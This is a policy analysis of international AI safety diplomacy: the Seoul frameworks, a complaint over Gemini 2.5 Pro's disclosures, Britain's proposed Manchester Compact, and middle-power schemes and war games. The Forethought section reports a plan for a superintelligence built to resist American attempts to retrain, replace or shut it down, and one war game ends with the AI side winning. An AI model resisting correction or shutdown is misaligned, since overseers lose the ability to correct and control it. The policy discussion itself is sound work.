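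France returned to the subject of AI safety with the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) adds that outside testing applies only "where appropriate" and that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

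Canada was the only one of the five host countries to sign the Paris Call at its launch, alongside the Netherlands, Bahrain, Finland, France and Norway. Google did not sign, so the call does not cover DeepMind.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are the best test of this kind of diplomacy because they required a public document by a set deadline, which anyone could check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with its risk thresholds, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The law firm Freshfields notes that the thresholds were due before the French summit in February 2025, and that each company would choose its own. A company could therefore keep its promise by setting a threshold it never expected to reach.

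Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the other eight. Six of them had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a November 2025 paper, still counted eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

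Twelve companies, or 60%, published roughly on time, and there was little sign of progress over the next eight months. The result is better than the percentage alone would indicate, because the twelve include nearly all the leading American developers. But Mistral's absence is embarrassing for France, which hosted the summit that served as the deadline. Mistral has since signed the more demanding Paris Call.

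Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria, based on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company planned to identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how it assigned responsibility for them. The scores were low. The researchers acknowledge that this may be natural in such a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

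Their study rates only what companies wrote. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring behaviour, though it covers an earlier set of American pledges. It scored 16 companies on what they had done to fulfil those pledges, and the average was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Cohere of Canada and Stability AI of Britain were both in the lower group, so these companies' being based in host countries did not put them ahead. The US government, which has far more power over these companies than Britain has, also got only about half of what they had promised.

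Outsiders could check compliance with the Seoul commitments more thoroughly if companies gave them access. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends considering specific controls that a reviewer can verify, as financial auditors do. For example, a promise to "test models adequately" might become a rule that testers get at least three weeks and that a named manager signs their report. Even then, the company could rewrite the framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and 2026. Some revisions may well be improvements, but a reviewer has to establish which version applied when the company made a decision.

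The British government was more satisfied. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*).

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was accused of breaking the commitments during the five weeks after it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. The accusation tested how Britain would respond to an alleged breach.

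On 3 April a Google manager said there was no safety report because the release was "experimental", although Google had already offered the model to all its free users. Google published a short model card, its usual form of safety report, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it published a 17-page version that gave details of specific tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them. When Fortune asked that month whether the British or American institute had tested the model, Google did not answer.

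PauseAI's campaigners based their case on two of the commitments: to assess a model's risks before deploying it, taking account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved. In the open letter published on 29 August, the sixty parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne and the Bishop of Oxford, accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan reported that the signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their work.

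Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the British institute and others. It told TIME that three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had also tested the model, but acknowledged that the British institute had received the model only after its release.

The charge about testing is weaker than it sounds, because Google said it had tested the model before release, and the commitments did not require early access for any government or publication of the results by a set date. The complaint about disclosure is stronger. Google had promised to explain the role of governments, but it avoided a direct question in April and answered only in August, when a magazine was about to publish the accusation.

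The British government is not known to have acted against Google. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the law that would have let him do so had stalled. That December the government signed its memorandum with DeepMind.

Having DeepMind in London does make Google an easier target for British protesters, peers and reporters, even if ministers stay out of the dispute. PauseAI's British director told TIME that his group focused on Google because it was nearby, although other companies had apparently broken their promises too. OpenAI, for example, had published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late.

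The pressure may have had a small effect. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it announced that the British institute had received early access and named the same three private testers. This met part of the letter's demands within three months. Google may have planned it anyway, since its rivals were already giving the institute early models, but it also had reason to avoid another public accusation.

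### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham's proposal of 30 November 2026 is the most ambitious attempt by a host country to set the terms for AI safety since Bletchley. He announced it after receiving the AI Security Institute's warning, and wants G20 countries to sign it at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office listed four "guardrails", which leave most practical questions unanswered.

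| Guardrail | What remains undefined |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Which tests would show this, and for which models |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, how quickly, and whether models used only inside a company are covered |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Who chooses the experts, what they may see and what happens if they find a problem |
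| AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it | How anyone would measure this, and what it means for models that anyone can download |

The same announcement describes a precise duty under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours or face fines. The Compact has no equivalent yet, and Burnham has not said whether it would be binding, whether companies would sign it or who would check compliance.

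The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the United States hosts the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. The standards will be a basis for discussion, so governments can still weaken or ignore them. If they specify how long testers need and what access they must have, they will be more useful than the four guardrails, even if nobody signs the Compact.

Burnham also took his concerns to the companies, calling Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis to ask what their own research was showing, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. There is no public record that he asked for a specific concession or mentioned anything a company would lose by refusing. He planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI next. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Gemini, was not on the published list of calls.

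Britain has something to offer other governments. Burnham promised to share the institute's expertise with them, and the institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the United States already had one. A government with this view will not concede much in exchange for British help in writing international rules.

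Chatham House has given Britain two pieces of advice that are hard to follow at once. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) agreed that the G20 presidency gives Britain a chance to lead on preventing a loss of control, but said it needs the participation of the United States and China. A group of middle powers could agree on strict terms fairly quickly, but if Britain also wants American and Chinese signatures, it will probably have to accept weaker terms or wait longer.

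The G20 is an awkward place to resolve this. It includes both great powers, but it works by consensus, and only two of the five host countries, Britain and Canada, are members. SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder* recounts a precedent for proceeding without the United States: the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 despite an American boycott. That would be a poor model for the Compact, because the United States has authority over most frontier developers. World Commerce Review's *Preparing for a new G20 alignment* expects Britain to work through "coalitions of the willing" on subjects such as AI safety. Such a coalition would resemble the Paris Call, which Britain did not sign at its launch. Three weeks later, Britain proposed its own text.

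Developers may release several more generations of models before anyone signs in Manchester, given that Anthropic announced four Mythos models between April and November 2026. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubts that Burnham will keep to his schedule, judging by his first four months in office. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain has put an international agreement ahead of its own legislation, so a delay in Manchester could also delay a British law.

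### Whether promises harden into rules

Supporters of summits argue that the host sets the agenda and that voluntary promises later become law. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) credited Bletchley with prompting faster action elsewhere, citing an American executive order issued just before the summit. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The summit may have affected the order's timing, but American officials had been working on it for months. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

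The spread of testing institutes is better evidence of middle-power influence than joint declarations are. Ten other countries have set up bodies like Britain's, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). These bodies have budgets and staff, so they are harder to abandon than a declaration. However, the new institutes have no more power than Britain's to make a developer hand over a model.

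Safety frameworks have come closest to becoming law. Under California's law, a company that does not follow its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million, and signatories to the EU's code of practice are expected to produce a similar document. Legislators could ask for frameworks partly because companies had already written them and could not easily argue that the task was impossible. Britain helped to spread the idea, which became law in California and gained legal backing in the EU but has no legal force in Britain.

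Declarations can matter without the great powers' signatures because companies can make promises without their governments. The Seoul frameworks came from developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic matter more to the Paris Call than most of the countries that signed it. Great-power signatures also do not guarantee substance. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither declaration obliged developers to do anything.

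Sceptics are right that companies may not keep a promise once it becomes hard to keep, because the American government can forbid them to keep it or help them escape it. Agreement among middle powers can therefore change what developers publish and how they organise their tests, but it probably can't stop them from releasing a model that the American government also wants released.

A crisis could change the American position. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The institute's standards might then matter most as a draft that governments could adopt quickly. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests starting with the narrower aim of keeping criminals from using advanced models, because the United States and China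 both have a great deal to protect. That would be easier to agree on than human control of AI, but it would not address the danger that worries Burnham most.

### What companies would have done anyway

A company may sign a declaration because it already does what the text requires, so crediting the host country means estimating what the company would have done without the summit. The Seoul frameworks allow a rough estimate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, explains that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The other nine publishers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, followed within ten months, most of them in February 2025, around the deadline. That timing is unlikely to be chance, so the summit probably hastened several frameworks and may have led to some that would not otherwise exist.

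The Seoul summit alone could have prompted at most nine of the frameworks, but British diplomacy may also have influenced the three earlier ones. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, while Britain was preparing for the Bletchley summit and asking developers for their safety policies. DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. Neither company was working in isolation from the summits, so there is no clear period before their influence to use as a comparison.

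The three Chinese signatories made the same promise as the American companies, with the same deadline, but none had published a framework by November 2025, so signing was evidently not enough. The American companies also faced customers, reporters and staff who might hold them to the promise. A host country can strengthen that pressure, but it did not create it.

Promises are best tested when keeping them would require a company to give up something it wants. Writing a framework takes some staff time, but delaying a launch can lose customers to a rival. No signatory is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a model because it crossed a threshold set under the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview came closest, but the company did not attribute it to a promise to any government.

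Within six months of the Paris summit, where the host had lost interest in safety and it had dropped off the agenda, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, Meta published a thin one on Llama 4, OpenAI chose not to publish one for GPT-4.1, and xAI released Grok 4 without one. This is consistent with the earlier summits having kept companies more careful. However, the Trump administration took office at almost the same time and competition was intense, so the summit may have had little to do with it.

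Britain could make the Manchester Compact easier to judge by recording, before anyone signs, how each developer already tests its models, reports incidents and admits outside experts. If a company then gave testers three weeks instead of one, or reported an incident it would previously have kept to itself, the change could be measured against that record.

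## Proposals and scenarios for using leverage together

No group of middle powers is known to have jointly withheld chips, chipmaking machines or market access to change how companies develop AI. Several proposals describe how they might do this, or how they might use the same assets for other goals. These proposals show what may be possible and where a plan could fail, but they are not evidence that one would work. Only one of the four main strategies is designed mainly to make AI safer.

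### A trade coalition against superintelligence

Researchers at Conjecture and ControlAI, two London AI safety organisations, want middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Their plan builds on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which assumes that once AI does most AI research, the best system will also improve the fastest, so the leader's advantage will keep growing. In its model, a race between superpowers ends with one of them dominating the world, a war started by the side that is losing, or AI that nobody can control.

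Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could slow the AI race by withholding supplies, but the model predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a handful of years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but they would find it hard to define what would trigger an attack, and they could not start with a small step.

The remaining option in the model is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower. The wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and then respects its ally's independence when nothing forces it to. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met, given that the others had been met, the wager would succeed only 24% of the time. Those odds are invented, and the case for pessimism is weaker if the leader's advantage does not keep growing. The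 model covers a plateau in AI progress separately and includes no detailed forecast for it.

The proposed coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. A country that pursued dangerous research outside an agreed inspection system would face sanctions, then broad embargoes, and eventually complete economic isolation. Members would impose each penalty together so that the target could not easily retaliate against a single member. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

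The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The shares below use rounded 2025 figures from the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Possible members | Share of GDP | Share of population | Both thresholds met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Canada, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan | 7% | 2% | No |
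| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 7% | 3% | No |
| EU, UK and Canada | 23% | 7% | No |
| EU, the five host countries, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland | 33% | 10% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |

The population threshold is harder to meet. Without India, the large group of rich countries in the table would need at least four more members with large populations, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India would be hard to recruit because it signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. The EU would also be hard to recruit, because its sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments.

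The thresholds are also based on size rather than control over chips. The EU and India could activate the agreement without Taiwan's factories or South Korea's memory chips, but the four countries most important to chip production could not, even though they include Japan, which has a large economy.

Setting a threshold helps with recruitment, because a country can sign early while giving up little until enough others have joined. After that, membership becomes very demanding. Governments that were alarmed to lose two American models for 18 days in June would have to restrict imports of American AI services themselves, perhaps for years. The United States could offer any wavering member continued access and relief from retaliation, and keeping members from accepting such offers is probably the plan's weakest step. Leicht calls the plan "admirably honest" about what stopping the superpowers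 would take, but thinks it would be impossible to sell because it has no way out and richly rewards defectors.

If the coalition held, the pressure it needed to apply for safety would depend on how dangerous the superpowers already thought superintelligence was. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium is in a state's own interest under certain conditions. In a simplified example without rivals, a government thinks that losing control would be ten times as bad as success would be good. It should then prefer not to build superintelligence if the chance of losing control is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Sanctions might persuade a government that put the chance at 7%, but they would have to be much stronger to persuade one that put it at 0.1%. Real governments also worry that a rival will continue in secret, so they would need a way to check that rivals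 had stopped.

The coalition's designers accept that timing matters, because a superpower that believes it is close to total victory may tolerate even complete economic isolation.

### Helping the United States in return for access

Forethought, an Oxford research organisation, has published a plan in which middle powers accept the race to superintelligence and make themselves useful to the likely winner. The plan is based on the expectation that American companies will develop superintelligence first, though China might. Middle powers would help the United States stay ahead and would receive frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies, and using AI so widely that the companies would lose a lot of money by cutting them off.

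An ally also needs an alternative in case the United States refuses. Forethought proposes that allies credibly threaten to turn to China, ultimately by selling it chips and chip-making equipment instead of supplying the United States. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because Taiwan could hardly strengthen the country it fears will invade it, and the Dutch cannot build ASML's machines without American parts. China is a more realistic alternative as a source of AI models, because anyone can download its open-weight ones, but these are some months behind the leading American models. Preparing to switch sides would also make American officials less willing to rely on an ally's help.

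Even a good deal might not last once superintelligence made allied help unnecessary. Forethought suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. An American government would have to want the deal very badly to accept them, and the switches would be an obvious target for hackers.

Most of this plan would secure access, but its later stage concerns how developers build AI. Middle powers would demand a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. They could begin with modest requests that could make AI safer, asking to see the rules that govern AI used by the American government and arguing that military AI should obey international law.

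The full demand is much riskier. To bind the United States permanently, the AI would have to resist American attempts to retrain it, replace it or turn it off. Forethought acknowledges that this would mean irrevocably handing over political and military power, which many other safety proposals aim to prevent. Forethought also wants middle powers to demand a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, but thinks the United States might refuse.

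### Trading data-centre sites for models

*The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, an essay by Coleman and Lawrence published by the Centre for British Progress, proposes that the taskforce Burnham has set up under Lord Vallance offer American companies favourable terms for building data centres in exchange for guaranteed British access to frontier models. American developers are short of sites, power and local tolerance for data centres. If Washington restricted access again, companies with money invested in Britain would have a reason to lobby on Britain's behalf.

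The United Arab Emirates offers a precedent. According to Chatham House, the country used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, and to gain access to advanced models. It had far more cheap energy and spare money to offer than Britain does. Its deal also centred on OpenAI, so the June order against Anthropic did not really test that deal.

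Britain would first have to make its sites competitive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the finances of data centres and found that how quickly they start running matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. In the model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Coleman and Lawrence cite a Carnegie estimate that a data centre of that size is worth 19% less in Britain than in the United States, mostly because the grid connection takes ten months longer. If delay costs as much in Britain as in the United States, cutting those ten months would be worth a little over $400 million to the owner.

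Most of this would only bring Britain level with the United States. A company with an equally good site in Texas has no reason to give Britain anything extra. Britain would gain leverage only if good American sites were scarce, as Coleman and Lawrence believe they are, or if it could offer better terms. Better terms would partly mean giving up grid capacity and electricity that other industries want.

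The guarantee is the weakest step, because an order like the one in June would override it. Coleman and Lawrence partly recognise this. They also want enough computing under British control to keep essential services running during an interruption, with open models as a fallback. They write that the June controls also cut off the AI Security Institute, which public accounts had left unclear.

The proposed trade of sites for models would secure access to the models but would not make them safer. Britain could add a condition that the institute test each model before it runs in British data centres. A developer might accept this more readily than a power to delay its worldwide launch, though it could avoid the condition by running new models elsewhere.

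Coleman and Lawrence's more promising idea for safety is to fund technology for verifying a future slowdown by the United States and China. They compare it to a speed camera, because each side would need to know that the other was not secretly training new models. The British government could start by buying equipment from firms such as Amodo in Sheffield. Britain would then have something both superpowers needed, but only if they wanted to slow down.

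### A shared frontier laboratory

Allies could also try to build their own frontier AI in case the United States refuses to sell it to them. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a group of democracies could create a frontier laboratory for about $500 billion over four years. He warns that he is not an expert on chips or data centres and hopes only to get the order of magnitude right.

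| Expense | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented computing at the start | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

Some of Leicht's component estimates are rough. He budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but paying each of them $8 million a year for four years would cost only $4.8 billion, though the difference hardly affects the total. He told Reed (2026) in June that every six months of delay would add around $100 billion, so by his estimate the total cost is now nearer $600 billion.

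Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders of a new laboratory. If they paid for everything, the original cost estimate would come to about 0.5% of their combined GDP each year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that five American technology companies expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Leicht considers comparisons with this spending misleading, because those companies need computing for billions of customers while the laboratory could concentrate on research.

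Governments would put in money they could not easily withdraw and own shares in the laboratory, as European states did with Airbus. Experienced researchers would run it like a private company, and a senior official from each country would handle relations with that country's government. Leicht thinks the laboratory might match the frontier within two years if all went well. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American protection. The laboratory could therefore lack much of the best research talent and memory-chip production outside the United States and China.

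The coalition's laboratory would need American chips, and at first its researchers would also need American coding agents. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in case the US government blocks chip sales. The coalition would threaten to withhold lithography machines and raw materials, as well as memory chips if East Asian countries had joined. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to argue the laboratory's case to the US government, since it needs those supplies and likes having many customers.

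Bargaining theory gives the shield some support because Washington would only have to let Nvidia keep selling, a smaller concession than regulating its own AI companies. But American officials might not see the concession as small if they believed the laboratory would produce another dangerous model outside their control. The plan therefore depends on them underestimating the project for long enough. Leicht himself expects no group of governments to fund it.

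A successful laboratory would give its members secure access and a developer they could regulate directly. It would not slow American or Chinese companies, and might push them to move faster. It would also face pressure to cut its testing short while spending taxpayers' money to catch up. Adding another competitor to the race is a serious drawback if the aim is safety, though Leicht dismisses this objection.

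Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends a cheaper option, a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, mainly to keep the market competitive. Leicht replies that such a model solves the wrong problem, because allies can buy the best US models if the United States keeps selling them, and a follower will struggle to copy them without access if it withholds them. He is probably too strict, because a slightly weaker model could keep a hospital or tax office running during a cut-off, but it would give its owners little say over frontier safety.

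### Leicht's case against seeking leverage over development

Leicht has a more basic objection to using middle powers to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He thinks this fails because it depends on political conditions that have disappeared. Foreign rules spread most easily when officials can settle them quietly and companies adapt before politicians take much interest. Those conditions helped Europe's data-protection law produce a Brussels effect. AI is now a major political issue, and he expects even a Democratic administration to resist foreign control over American developers.

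He also argues that trying does harm. American supporters of AI safety already face accusations that they want to import European regulation. If safety groups openly encouraged allies to pressure the United States, he expects people to believe the accusation and Washington to become more hostile to any international agreement.

Third, Leicht argues that a government has limited bargaining power with the United States, and that its voters will want that power used to protect their own jobs and security. Advisers who ask the government to sacrifice those interests for the world may lose credibility, and with it their influence over defences the country badly needs. He wants them to work on protection against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, and on the economic shock if American AI replaces local workers. The US government could tax the companies that profit, while a middle power might lose both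 jobs and tax revenue.

Leicht's argument is a good reason not to ask one small country to confront Washington, but it is less convincing as a claim that outsiders cannot affect AI development. He concedes that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", although using it would be "economically suicidal". He worries that they might use it anyway if AI left them desperate. His earlier essay *The Awareness Gap* described Dutch export controls on ASML machines as a tempting last resort.

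A desperate country's threat is more believable because the country has less to lose by carrying it out. But by the time a country became that desperate, the superpowers might have replaced what it supplies. The Netherlands or Taiwan could find that its threat becomes believable only once its supplies no longer matter much. This is a reason to bargain early, and to ask for a concession small enough that the other side might agree to it without a crisis.

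Pooling assets could also make a threat more believable. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, answers Leicht by proposing that allies combine their chokepoints to bargain for access before they spend anything on a shared laboratory. They might pool Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. The same organisation could later be used for the laboratory if the members stayed together, and otherwise they would have learned that they couldn't without losing $500 billion. guywj acknowledges that ASML gave the Dutch almost no leverage and that Washington might split members from the coalition one at a time. The proposal is about access, but a coalition that had proved it could stay together might also ask for outside testing.

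Leicht's criticism also applies more to threats than to expertise. Britain's institute found weaknesses that developers then fixed, and such fixes sometimes improve a model for everyone. The same staff can also help protect British banks and hospitals. *Brokerage in the Black Box* offers a related reply in its case for trusted certifiers. A government can take either route without sabotaging its alliance with the United States, but only if it is invited to take part.

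Some safety advocates also reply that preventing a loss of control is itself a national interest. Leicht acknowledges this argument in a footnote and says that nobody has had much success promoting it. Since then, Burnham has made human control central to the Manchester Compact, which suggests that at least one government is open to the argument.

### Treaties led by the United States and China

Many proposals for stopping or slowing AI begin with the superpowers. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a report that recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

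The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level, so the limit would make secret training very slow. The agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

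Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by a council, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states could join the agreement, but only some would get a place on the council, perhaps including those with "specific leverage over AI development". The council would be kept small so that it can change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow once the two superpowers agree, and sanctions could be used against those that do not.

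Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects governments to be able to track new AI chips as long as production stays this concentrated. Inspectors would need cooperation from host countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. In return, these countries could ask for a seat on the council, which seems more realistic than trying to force the superpowers into an agreement.

Middle powers may not have long to use their leverage. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need only 10<sup>24</sup> in about four years at the lowest rate, or just over one at the highest. Controls on large numbers of chips would then have to become much more intrusive.

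MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition of middle powers could meet part of that condition, but American companies design most of the chips and run much of the cloud. The Conjecture and ControlAI plan is meant to solve this by pressuring the superpowers to join an inspection system like the one in MIRI's draft. The two designs are therefore technically compatible but differ on who has to move first.

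### War games with and without middle powers

War games could test whether such coalitions hold together, but the best-known ones mostly put players in American or Chinese roles. RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises on crises caused by very advanced AI. According to Girven, it had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended an American response. These runs can show how Americans might treat allies, but not what the allies would do.

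Intelligence Rising, another tabletop exercise, simulates a race between states and AI developers, with the United States and China as its main governments. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. In that part of the game, the great powers might fight over Taiwan, but Taiwan's government did not bargain for itself.

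In one game of a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, a worried and competent American government proposed a pause and got one. China made a counterproposal but could not win over even economic partners like Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the Americans. A later game, which included a European player, began about nine months before superintelligence. China's government was competent and very worried about losing control of AI, but it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to compromise, and the AI side won easily. Missile strikes in that game destroyed many data centres, which made Taiwan more important because its monthly chip production was now a larger share of the world's computing.

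These results fit Leicht's pessimism about outside pressure and MIRI's focus on American participation. But they come from single sessions, and the organisers and players supplied many of the assumptions about what each country would do. A more useful test would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands separate players, each with their own voters and industries to protect. The American team could then privately offer each one a deal to leave the coalition, and the organisers could repeat the game with different players to see how often the coalition held together.
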